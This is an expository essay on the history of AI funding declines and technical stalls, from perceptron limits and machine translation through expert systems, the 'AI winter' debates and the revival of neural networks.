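Minsky and Papert studied more powerful machines than this. In their perceptrons, a first stage applies many small tests to a picture, and a final unit takes a weighted vote on the results. They asked what such a machine can do if each test covers only a small area. One of their proofs, about whether a figure is all in one piece, uses four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first is in two pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end joins them, but changing both leaves the figure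 in two pieces.

No single test covers both ends. If the machine classifies the first three figures correctly, the change on the left must push the total above the threshold, and so must the change on the right. When both ends change, the two increases add up, so the machine wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or argument again, applied to a visual task people might want a machine to do.

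Another result concerns parity, which is whether a picture has an odd or even number of black points. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes, states that at least one of the perceptron's tests must use every point to compute parity. On a grid of 400 sensors like the Mark I Perceptron's, that test would need all 400. Exclusive-or is the same problem with two points.

An extra layer removes the difficulty with exclusive-or. An added unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The final unit adds the two inputs, subtracts twice the added unit's output, and outputs 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. This gives the right answer in all four cases, so Minsky and Papert could not have proved that networks with more layers were incapable of such tasks. Their introduction even defines a machine that in effect has two layers, the "Gamba perceptron", in which each first-stage test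 is itself a weighted sum over the whole picture.

Their pessimism about further layers was an opinion, an "intuitive judgment" that the extension was "sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems harsh, given how little anyone could do with extra layers in 1969. A person can choose the weights for exclusive-or by hand, but recognising handwriting requires a training procedure to find them. When the network gives a wrong answer, the procedure must work out which of the middle units were responsible, and nobody had a good way of doing this. The sociologist Olazaran (1993) calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a part of the front that has fallen behind and holds up the rest.

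Later writers often overstated Minsky and Papert's theorems. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) write that the two argued neural networks would never be useful for real-world tasks, but Toosi and colleagues correctly say that the exclusive-or result was not a general critique of neural networks. Papert eventually mocked the legend in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, telling it as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are huntsmen sent to kill a jealous sister's rival. The idea neural networks had lacked was backpropagation, a training method that became widely used in the 1980s.

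### Missing background knowledge

The standard example from machine translation comes from Bar-Hillel (1960), *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Bar-Hillel imagined a passage in which Little John finds his toy box after looking for it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader understands that this pen is a playpen because a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. The dictionary and the grammar do not help with this. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work it out.

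Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, thought that the meaning of any word could be determined by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true for an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge of the world to the text. A program that associated "inkstand" with writing might translate "pen" correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand", but the same rule would make it mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

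Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He called this idea of a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", because the facts people know have no end. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Chauvet recounts a similar example from the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. People answer at once, although they have never seen it tried or memorised the answer. The common-sense knowledge problem, as AI researchers call it, is that a program needs a vast stock of everyday facts and a way to draw the relevant inference at the right moment.

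Bar-Hillel admitted he did not know how often such sentences occurred, and thought they might be rare in scientific texts. He concluded that people should edit what the machines produced. He also warned against what he called the "80% fallacy". A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program cuts these to about eighty, it appears nearly finished, but choosing among the rest may take many times as much effort.

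Other researchers disputed how much the example proved. Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read the sentence aloud to eight people without its context. Some said it made no sense or asked which kind of pen he meant. The test suggests that people also depend on the surrounding words, but it does not refute Bar-Hillel, whose claim was about the sentence in its paragraph. Masterman (1959) argued for the lower target of "reasonably idiomatic" fully automatic translation and thought it feasible.

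Dreyfus argued that the problem went beyond missing facts. "Stand near me" might mean pressed up against the speaker when said to a child in a crowd, or a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. The listener makes the phrase only as precise as the purpose requires. Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not do this, because it had to make every meaning exact. Each word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings also need settling, so the program would go round in a circle. In a related argument about betting on horses, he said that nobody can list in advance every fact that may decide a race, such as a jockey's quarrel with the owner or a horse's allergy to goldenrod.

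Programmers never wrote down enough rules and facts for good general translation. But today's language models run on digital computers and usually handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's. They represent each word as a long list of numbers and adjust those numbers based on the other words, so they do not have to fix one meaning before considering the next. They learned from enormous amounts of text which meanings are plausible.

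Bar-Hillel had allowed for something like this. Dreyfus quotes him as saying that machines would never consistently produce high-quality translations unless their programs enabled them to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Dreyfus also quotes Shannon's suggestion that language translation might need a computer that works with patterns and vague similarities. Dreyfus took this to mean a machine other than the digital computer, but digital computers turned out to need only a different kind of program.

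### Brittle rules and the cost of expert systems

Expert systems were partly an answer to the combinatorial explosion. If general search failed and detailed human knowledge worked, the obvious step was to collect that knowledge. Lighthill had already praised DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings, because its makers had studied the chemistry carefully.

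MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, used about 600 rules that its makers drew from long interviews with specialists. According to Toosi and colleagues, it diagnosed as well as experts and much better than junior doctors. But getting knowledge out of people this way was difficult, and Pitkäranta and Hyvönen name knowledge acquisition among the problems that led to the second AI winter. People who are good at something often cannot explain how they do it. Two pattern-recognition researchers whom Dreyfus cites had already written that people often did not know the basis of their own classifications.

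The rules also interact. With 600 rules there are 179,700 pairs, and although the rules in most pairs don't affect each other, a programmer who adds a rule has to find the existing ones it interacts with. DEC kept introducing new computer parts, so XCON's rules needed constant revision, and by the early 1990s the program had become too expensive to maintain. It is hard to say how much upkeep the program could justify, because estimates of its benefits differ widely. Toosi and colleagues credit XCON with $40 million of added revenue over nearly four years, while Russell and Norvig report savings of $40 million a year.

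Expert systems were also brittle: they worked well on ordinary cases but could make absurd mistakes on unusual ones. A program with rules only for blood infections will look for an infection in a patient who has swallowed poison, because it has no rule for identifying cases outside its subject. Its makers could add such a rule, but there is always another exception. This is the same common-sense problem, which keeping the subject narrow had hidden for a while.

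Faster computers would only have applied the same rules more quickly. Learning from examples later removed much of the need to interview experts, at least where examples were plentiful. It reduced brittleness less, since neural networks can also fail strangely on inputs unlike their training data.

### Neural networks in the 1990s

By 1990 researchers had backpropagation and a good design for image recognition, the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed in 1980. It was an ancestor of the networks that came to dominate image recognition after 2012. Yet networks with many layers remained hard to train. According to Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, researchers later added better training methods, new network designs, new activation functions, data from the web, and chips suited to parallel calculation. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen do not say which mattered most, and ranking them would be difficult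 because each addition made the others more effective.

The functions inside the units made networks with many layers hard to train. Backpropagation starts with the error in the network's output and passes a correction back through the layers. At each layer it multiplies the correction by the slope of the function that turns a unit's input into its output. Many networks used an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than one quarter. If the connection strengths are about 1, the correction is less than a millionth of its original size after ten layers, and the earliest layers learn almost nothing. Using a function with a slope of 1 for all positive inputs largely avoids this, which shows that the idea a field is missing can be a very simple one.

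A shortage of computing power also slowed progress. A network that connects every point in a small image of 100 by 100 points to 1,000 units has 10 million connections, and training on one image takes roughly three operations per connection. Going through a million images a hundred times therefore takes about 3 × 10^15 operations. At 10 million operations a second, a plausible speed for a workstation of the early 1990s, this would take nine and a half years. A chip that does ten trillion a second would finish in five minutes. Collecting a million images was also a formidable task before the web. With only a few thousand, so large a network can memorise its examples and do badly on new ones.

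A computer 1,000 times faster can train a neural network on 1,000 times as many examples in the same time, but it can search only three steps further when each step has ten options. Steady progress in hardware could therefore remove much of the obstacle to neural networks, even though it had done little for the theorem provers of the 1960s. In the 1990s, however, it was far from clear how good the networks would become once enough computing power was available.

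### One cause or several

Dreyfus traced the difficulties to the computer's reliance on counting out possibilities where people have a sense of what matters. Lighthill blamed a single cause, the combinatorial explosion, for trouble in theorem proving, speech recognition and general problem solving.

The two explanations overlap a good deal. A chess program that cannot tell which moves matter has to search them all, and a translation program has the same problem with the facts needed to understand a sentence. An expert system relies on specialists' judgments of what is relevant, so it fails outside their subject. Three of the five difficulties therefore plausibly have the same cause, which is that nobody knew how to make a machine judge what is relevant.

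The problem of relevance does not explain the exclusive-or result, which follows from four inequalities about a particular kind of unit and would be just as true if programmers had solved that problem. The networks of the 1990s had a workable method of learning what matters from examples, but were short of data, computing power and some technical improvements. *Making a Mind vs. Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) describes two rival schools, one using logic to solve problems and the other using statistics to learn. It would be surprising if such different approaches had always failed for the same reason.

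Later accounts can make the history look more uniform than it was. The ALPAC report was about machine translation, and Lighthill discussed neural networks only briefly and fairly sympathetically, in connection with the brain, yet Toosi and colleagues say that both reports mostly targeted neural network research. They also blame early researchers for copying the way people perform a task instead of analysing the task itself. Dreyfus made nearly the opposite complaint, that the programs left out how people really think. Both could be right if researchers were copying a mistaken picture of human thought, but a research manager would have responded to the two diagnoses in opposite ways.

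In each episode, researchers tried a method on a small problem, saw it work, and wrongly assumed that scaling it up would be enough to solve larger ones. How wrong they were depended on how quickly the difficulty grew, which they could not learn from a small demonstration. The four-phase pattern is therefore a poor guide to the length of a stall. A forecaster in 1990 who knew that neural networks mainly needed more computing power could have roughly estimated the wait from the trend in hardware. In 1969, forecasters had no comparable trend for estimating when someone would find a good way to train multilayer networks.

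## How funding and interest fell, and how far

Researchers needed continued funding while they waited for faster computers or a missing idea. In the standard history of AI, sponsors notice that results fall short of the promises and cut funding, people leave the field, and progress slows. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because sponsors sometimes keep funding disappointing work or cut promising work for unrelated reasons, and a cut at one laboratory may make little difference to the rest of the field.

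### Machine translation and ALPAC

The US agencies that had paid for machine translation were the first sponsors to lose patience. In April 1964 the president of the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). John Pierce, the sceptic from Bell Labs, chaired it.

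ALPAC's resulting report, *Language and Machines* (1966), was as much about economics as about computers. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee knew of no general scientific text that had been translated by machine without human help, and expected none soon. The committee also doubted that anyone needed machine translation. There were more human translators than work for them, and a government translation service charged $16 per thousand words and could have doubled its output immediately. Scientists who often used Russian papers could learn enough Russian to read them in a full-time course of six or ten weeks. Unedited machine output cost less than human translation but was slow and painful to read, and editing it raised the cost above that of many satisfactory human translations.

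Most of these arguments would also have counted against a much better program. Machine translation had to beat cheap and plentiful human translators to justify its budget, and it could have improved every year and still not beaten them.

The sponsors' disappointment began before the ALPAC report. According to Nelson, the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years. The report therefore cannot have started the decline, though it probably made it harder to reverse. One of the main projects, at Georgetown University, had received about $1.3 million directly from the CIA. Its director, Ross Macdonald, admitted that exaggerated claims had put many people off machine translation, and then predicted that it would be freely usable within four to five years.

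The committee still recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, as a science in its own right. Pierce suggested that the National Science Foundation spend $2.5 to $3 million a year on it. That was more than the agencies had spent on machine translation, which averaged $1.6 million a year by Dreyfus's figure of $16 million over ten years. But most funded work on language at the time aimed at full-scale machine translation, as Hutchins (1996) points out in his review of the report. Those groups would have had to change their subject to benefit from the new money. Some translation projects carried on anyway, including one at Wayne State University, according to the translation company Pangeanic.

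The existing programs were still of some use. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used unedited machine translations from Russian for two years. The service was no cheaper than human translation, but it was much faster. The programs did not get worse when the agencies lost interest, but the agencies gave up most of the effort to improve them.

### Defence money in the 1970s

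In the 1960s, American AI research depended heavily on money from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The agency chose well-connected groups without formal competition and did not require specific results. AI research also needed large computers and had no products to sell, so a laboratory that lost ARPA's funding had few other possible sponsors.

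The funding rules then changed, which histories usually date to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which tied defence research money to military purposes. Haigh instead cites a 1973 law that explicitly barred ARPA from funding work without a direct connection to military needs. In his account, Congress acted because of Vietnam-era concerns that the military was gaining too much power over university research. Whichever date is better, this motive was unrelated to AI's progress.

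Disappointment may still have affected how DARPA applied the rule. Hans Moravec later told the writer Daniel Crevier that his colleagues had promised DARPA far too much, and that officials there talked of teaching some of them a lesson by cutting their $2 million-a-year contracts to almost nothing. His account is reasonable evidence that some officials had lost patience, but weak evidence for the size of the cuts, because he was recalling what officials had said.

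The speech-understanding programme, the most famous case, began in 1971 as a five-year effort to build systems that could recognise speech from a limited vocabulary almost as fast as people spoke. The teams demonstrated their final systems in 1976, at the end of the planned five years. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the goals, largely because its makers had built in information about what a speaker might say. These dates are hard to reconcile with a popular story that DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974 because it felt cheated by a system that understood words only in a particular order.

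*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a 1984 conference panel at which an audience member asked about this episode, saying that people had seen the programme as a failure and that speech research had then been cut back severely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA replied that he had not been there at the time, but that from what colleagues had told him, the agency had sacrificed the programme to newer things it wanted to do, while the bulk of its AI work "stayed intact". His account is second-hand, and he was speaking for DARPA, which gave him a reason to sound reassuring. But if he was right, even the best-known American cut of the decade reflected a change of priorities, and most of DARPA's AI work survived it.

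Speech recognition kept improving because IBM paid for its own research. By 1984, an IBM system could reliably transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, though a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence (Haigh, *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM).

### Lighthill and the British research council

The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science in Britain. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill about a review of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) described the result as an independent report. He charged the council £491.40 for 39 days' work.

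In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to reconstruct how the report came about, and found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify ending funding for Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important centre of AI research in Britain. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) is more cautious, saying that Lighthill received quite a strong steer but that his conclusions were clear however much it influenced him.

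Lighthill approved of using computers to automate industrial work and to study the brain. He condemned the research that was supposed to connect the two, which he identified mainly with building robots. Agar notes the irony that Michie, in an earlier report to the same council, had divided the field in almost the same way. Michie drew it as a dumb-bell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them.

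Agar thinks Lighthill's criticism followed from his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. According to an obituary that Agar cites, Lighthill once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. Someone with this outlook might well have disliked a general-purpose robot project even if it had been on schedule. The Lighthill report is therefore weaker evidence that missed promises led to cuts than it first appears. Its technical criticism was genuine, but the council seems to have had a view before reading it.

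The effect of the council's change of policy on British AI is also disputed. Popular histories say that the report led to the complete dismantling of AI research in Britain, though they also name Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex as places where it continued. Lighthill claimed nearly the opposite in November 1982, when he wrote to John Kingman, by then head of the council, that the reorganisation after his report "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines.

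Lighthill was defending his own record, so a review from the month before is more useful. In it, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. So Edinburgh still had a group that they considered worth building up but short of people and equipment. The council's yearly spending on AI before and after 1973 would be better evidence than these opinions. Large-scale funding returned in 1983, when the British government started the £350 million Alvey programme for computing research, which included AI.

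Some histories add that Lighthill's report made American sponsors ask harder questions. Haigh finds it unclear whether an attack on one controversial laboratory had this effect, or how it could have. The report came out in the same year as the law that he thinks restricted ARPA, so the fall in American budgets is weak evidence that the report influenced them.

### Where "AI winter" comes from

The term "AI winter" came into use after the cuts of the 1970s. It became known through a 1984 panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. According to popular accounts, Minsky and Roger Schank, two researchers who remembered the previous decade, warned of a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, sponsors would cut their funding, and serious research would end.

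According to the printed transcript, Minsky was not on the panel. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale University, introduced the term but said that "some" were already using it, so who coined it is unknown. Someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant a cut in funding for nuclear weapons. Schank did predict trouble, but he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried about large companies, which were filling their new AI groups with people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, he said, the companies' presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense.

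Some accounts list John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built DEC's expert system XCON, among those who gave the warning, but he argued against it. He doubted that disappointed people would withdraw their money. A manager might expect too much of a program, underestimate the training needed to build one, assume that every project would succeed, or believe that a finished program would never make mistakes. In each case, John McDermott thought, the manager would learn better and carry on, as long as a reasonable fraction of the programs were useful. His own program was the industry's best example, so he had an unusually favourable view of the industry. But his objection is a good one, because firms regularly buy software that does less than they hoped without giving up on software, and the standard history rarely deals with it.

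A businessman in the audience said that his company had four people working on modest applications and was already trying to drop the term "AI". Schank said he wished he could hear how it worked out two years later, and the man answered, "We'll still be here."

### The collapse of the late 1980s

Drew McDermott had described a worst case for the next five years, though he considered it unlikely. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that by the end of the decade it was taking place "just as described". That is true of much of what McDermott listed.

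| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the land vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere and Japan's government immediately gets out of computing | The project missed its aims but continued into the 1990s |
| Every start-up company fails | Most companies selling Lisp products failed by the early 1990s |
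| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field, but some companies kept their systems running |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get, but university groups survived |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first. Lisp was the favourite programming language of American AI researchers. A Lisp program keeps checking what kind of data it is handling and reclaims unused memory, and around 1980 ordinary computers were slow at this. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to do it faster. But makers of general-purpose workstations, such as Sun Microsystems, were improving their machines quickly, and software companies produced good versions of Lisp for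 them. By 1987 a customer could run the same programs at comparable speed on a cheaper computer that was also useful for other work. According to a common estimate, an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within a year.

This collapse does not fit neatly into the four-phase pattern. The Lisp-machine makers failed because ordinary computers had become so good. No AI program worked less well as a result, and if anything, AI research became cheaper. But if one counts only companies and sales, the collapse looks the same as a technical failure.

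The market for expert-system software is a better fit. The systems had been sold as replacements for scarce and expensive specialists, but buyers had to hire new specialists to maintain them, and a shortage of AI staff had driven up wages. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its expert systems, a number few companies could afford. Haigh compares this market with the one for relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases also began with a bold and disputed idea, went through impressive prototypes, and reached customers through start-ups with university connections. Their industry thrived and produced Oracle. Both markets had excitement and a rush of start-ups, so these alone cannot explain why one collapsed.

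Strategic Computing comes closest to the standard chain. DARPA won support for the programme from Congress in 1983 by promising military applications. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and DARPA's leaders moved the money to numerical computing. Even in this case, federal budget cuts contributed to the loss of funding. The vehicle research that DARPA had paid for at Carnegie Mellon became an important basis for later self-driving cars, so the cancelled project still led to technical progress.

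Japan's Fifth Generation project had influenced other countries partly because they saw it as a threat. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, had campaigned for public money by warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television manufacturing. The project's failure to produce machines that could converse with their users embarrassed the AI field, and probably also removed one of the best arguments for spending on AI in Washington and London. If the project had succeeded, Western budgets might have stayed high for years.

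In *Between the Booms*, Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999, and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. He also found that by 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language books less than a third as often as at its peak. Start-ups could not find investors, and research students and young researchers had fewer openings.

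Established academics were much safer. Haigh has found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that AI professors moved to other subjects in large numbers. Part of the decline was a change of name. Companies went on using encoded rules to automate complicated processes, but in the 1990s they called this "business logic". Many people working on neural networks preferred to say that they did machine learning. Any measure that relies on the words "artificial intelligence" will miss this work. The decline may not have reached every country. In South Korea, funding for AI and publications about it rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

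### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh calls the second winter the real one and denies that there was a broad winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what are supposed to have been the worst years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was gaining ground within computing. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and books mentioned artificial intelligence increasingly often throughout the decade.

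He attributes the gloomier version to the people who wrote it. The loss of easy DARPA money hurt a few famous laboratories most. Their staff and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so people came to remember those laboratories' bad decade as a bad decade for the whole field.

These figures measure interest, not funding. A student who joined SIGART out of curiosity counts the same as a professor who had lost a grant. Computer science was also growing fast, with US universities awarding 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject around 1970 and 15,121 a decade later. Some of those students would have taken an interest in AI whatever DARPA was doing. Haigh presents the data as a first step and acknowledges that people at the most visible laboratories may have suffered.

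Still, the membership of the field's main newsletter group nearly tripled in five years, which is hard to reconcile with a general winter in the 1970s. The field as a whole probably grew while several sponsors made severe cuts in particular places. They cut machine translation in the United States, speech research at DARPA and Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh at different times and for partly different reasons, and later writers grouped these cuts together as "the first AI winter". The decline after 1986 was much broader, since conference attendance, private investment and government programmes all fell within a few years of each other.

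### What happened to capability

The figures for money, members and attendance do not measure how good the programs were. During the supposed first winter, Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built the medical program MYCIN. John McDermott wrote the first version of XCON, with 480 rules, in a programming language that other researchers had developed with DARPA money. The expert-system boom thus grew out of work done during the supposed winter. Lighthill himself had high praise for SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about a simulated table of blocks, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer". His caution was justified, since Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the program's famous dialogue and that it was never robust enough to work reliably.

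Funding and results diverged even more in the second winter. Deep Blue won its chess match in 1997, and dictation software for home computers was usable by the end of the decade, around when conference attendance was lowest. Other methods were on the rise, but progress on symbolic AI's larger aims, such as general language understanding, did stall. That stall began before the money ran out. Schank told the 1984 panel that ten years earlier he had expected to solve his problems in ten years, and that he now might not manage it in fifty.

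Schank also complained that the boom was damaging research. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more money for science than scientists to fund, because companies were hiring the scientists as developers. Schank feared that young researchers were beginning to think a doctorate meant building another expert system. If he was right, the field was learning less in 1984, when it was well funded, than it had when it was smaller and poorer. Ohlander, on the same panel, disagreed and thought there was room for both scientists and engineers. Nobody on the panel had a measure of research progress that could have settled the disagreement.

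## What became of stalled methods: standardisation and rebirth

The four-phase pattern ends with a stall, but the methods survived after sponsors lost interest. Some accounts therefore add a standardisation phase, in which surviving methods become ordinary, shared tools, and a rebirth phase, in which a stalled approach returns and starts a new round of success.

Dreyfus proposed neither standardisation nor rebirth as a phase, and the sequence that Armstrong and colleagues took from him ends with stalling. In *AI prediction case study 2*, they fault him for not foreseeing that researchers would develop new methods to overcome the problems he described. That is close to the idea of rebirth, but they don't make it a phase. *Better Future through AI* (Miikkulainen, Greenstein and colleagues, 2019) makes standardisation the first of four stages in the growth of a commercial technology, with no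 stall before it. There, the term means common formats that let different companies' products work together, as HTML did for web pages. It is unclear who first added the two extra phases to the four-phase pattern. They are best treated as a later extension and judged on the cases.

### How a method becomes an ordinary tool

Expert systems became standard tools under the name "business logic". Companies used them in the 1990s to apply rules such as sending any order above a customer's credit limit to a manager. The programs still checked conditions and carried out actions, but nobody claimed that they reasoned like experts. Without that claim, the rules could come from policies the company had already written down, so programmers no longer had to extract them from specialists in long interviews, which had been much of the hardest work. Rules also became central to network security, as the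 historian Thomas Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM.

Search followed a similar course. Many practical problems require choosing values that satisfy a set of conditions, such as drawing up a school timetable in which no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. AI researchers call this constraint satisfaction, and by the early 2000s their work on it was producing techniques with wide industrial uses. Economists and operations researchers had also long studied search and optimisation, but AI textbooks ignored the connection until Russell and Norvig published theirs in 1995. A shared definition of the problem lets people use a constraint-satisfaction program to draw up a timetable without having to decide whether the program is intelligent.

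Speech recognition is harder to fit into the phase. In the 1970s IBM wanted new uses for its mainframes, and a group under Fred Jelinek tried to recognise speech without giving the computer any knowledge of grammar or the world. Their system used a hidden Markov model, which combines two probabilities for each candidate word:

score = P(sound, given the word) × P(word, given the word before it)

If a speaker says "wheat flour", the first probability cannot separate "flour" from "flower", because they sound the same. But if "flour" follows "wheat" once in 20 cases and "flower" follows it once in 2,000, the program will rate "flour" a hundred times as likely, without any facts about baking.

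The program needed a lot of text to estimate such probabilities. Most of it came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research. Mitch Marcus of the University of Pennsylvania led work on a huge shared collection of training text. In 2011 Apple used the same basic approach in Siri, the iPhone's assistant.

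The statistical method developed as a rival to the knowledge-based approach, in a company group that did not think of its work as AI, so it is not an example of a method surviving a stall in AI. Work on the task continued but the method changed, which differs from how people usually describe the fifth phase.

The standard method didn't last either. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) reports that speech systems of this kind had separate parts for sounds, pronunciations and word sequences, and that adding training data stopped improving them much. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network researcher at Toronto, started a summer project at Microsoft. Within months he and two students had matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade.

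### A standard written during the excitement

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) deliberately tried to produce standards for software agents, which are programs that act for a user with some independence, for example by finding a cheap flight and booking it. In 1996 the agent researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that an information-based business that did not invest in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he and a colleague admitted that expectations had been too high, as Pitkäranta and Hyvönen recount.

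*A guided tour to FIPA* (Chiariglione, 1997) dates the idea for FIPA to December 1995 and the signing of its founding papers in Geneva to 5 September 1996. The founders believed that some agent technologies were already mature, that some needed standards to be useful, and that the group behind the MPEG video formats had shown how to write such standards. At a meeting in Tokyo that October, members chose four of twelve applications: personal assistants, travel, audio-visual entertainment, and the management of communications networks. They then planned a specification in seven parts. Three covered the technology, namely how to manage agents, how agents exchange messages with people and each other, and how they use other software. The other four explained how to build the applications.

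A FIPA message carries a label for its purpose, such as a request or a statement of fact, and the specification defines each label in formal logic. FIPA had field trials under way in July 1998. By August 2001 it listed the agent management part of its 1997 specification as obsolete and pointed readers to a replacement (FIPA, 2001).

Sources disagree about how much the effort achieved. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen write that FIPA's architecture has underpinned almost every industrial-grade platform for multi-agent systems. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, write that the standards never reached the scale of the open web. Both can be true, because a company that controls every agent in its network can impose a standard there much more easily than anyone can on the web.

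FIPA does not fit the fifth phase neatly, because it wrote its standard while excitement was high and before agents had many users. The telecommunications company BT, a founding member, argued in *FIPA* that agent technology could not succeed commercially without such a standard. But a common message format helps little if the programs using it cannot do much, which Petrova and colleagues think was the main problem. In speech recognition, people had a working method before they agreed on shared data, whereas in FIPA's case the agreement came first.

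### The AI effect

Once a program solves a problem, people often stop thinking the problem requires intelligence, a tendency known as the AI effect. The writer Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox", because other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. A well-known version, credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Reading printed text was once a central problem of AI and later became a routine feature of office scanners.

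The effect makes AI's record look worse than it is. If problems stop being called AI once they are solved, a list of AI problems made at any time will consist mostly of unsolved ones. A historian who looked only at work called AI in the late 1990s would miss dictation software and find a stall in capability that was partly due to labelling.

Some changes of label are fair, though. Early researchers expected that a machine would have to capture the core of human thought to play great chess, but Deep Blue won without doing so. People who then stopped counting chess as a sign of general intelligence had learned that a machine could play it well without thinking like a human. The complaint about moving goalposts is stronger when a critic has said in advance what would count, seen a machine do it, and then chosen a harder test.

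Researchers also dropped the name "AI" because it had become embarrassing. Toosi and colleagues report that AI researchers switched to titles such as "informatics" and "analytics" after the second winter. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen cite Ora Lassila, who helped design the Semantic Web, as suggesting that his field avoided the term in the early 2000s because people thought badly of it. Hinton and others had avoided the term "neural networks" in the early 1980s. A project can lose the label because it worked or because its backers need money, and only the first is evidence of success. Expert systems were probably given a new name in the 1990s more because of embarrassment than because of success.

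The bias is now reversed, because companies are glad to call their neural networks AI. Counts of anything labelled "AI" therefore exaggerate both the decline in a winter and the growth in a boom.

### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

Neural networks are the best example of rebirth. By the time AI became a normal part of computer science courses in the 1980s, its textbooks had dropped them. But many researchers, often in engineering schools, had always thought of their work as pattern recognition, and they carried on. Psychologists and others who wanted to model the brain were also interested. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an article in *Nature* showing how backpropagation could train networks with several layers, a method that Minsky and Papert's critics had lacked in 1969.

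Bell Labs began work on recognising handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service. This led to a useful product in 1996, when NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines. In 1994 David Brée, who led an AI group at Manchester University, described AI as mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three islands of success, the most recent being neural networks. Haigh, who had interviewed Brée while a student, was startled on rereading this later that anyone had thought neural networks were new.

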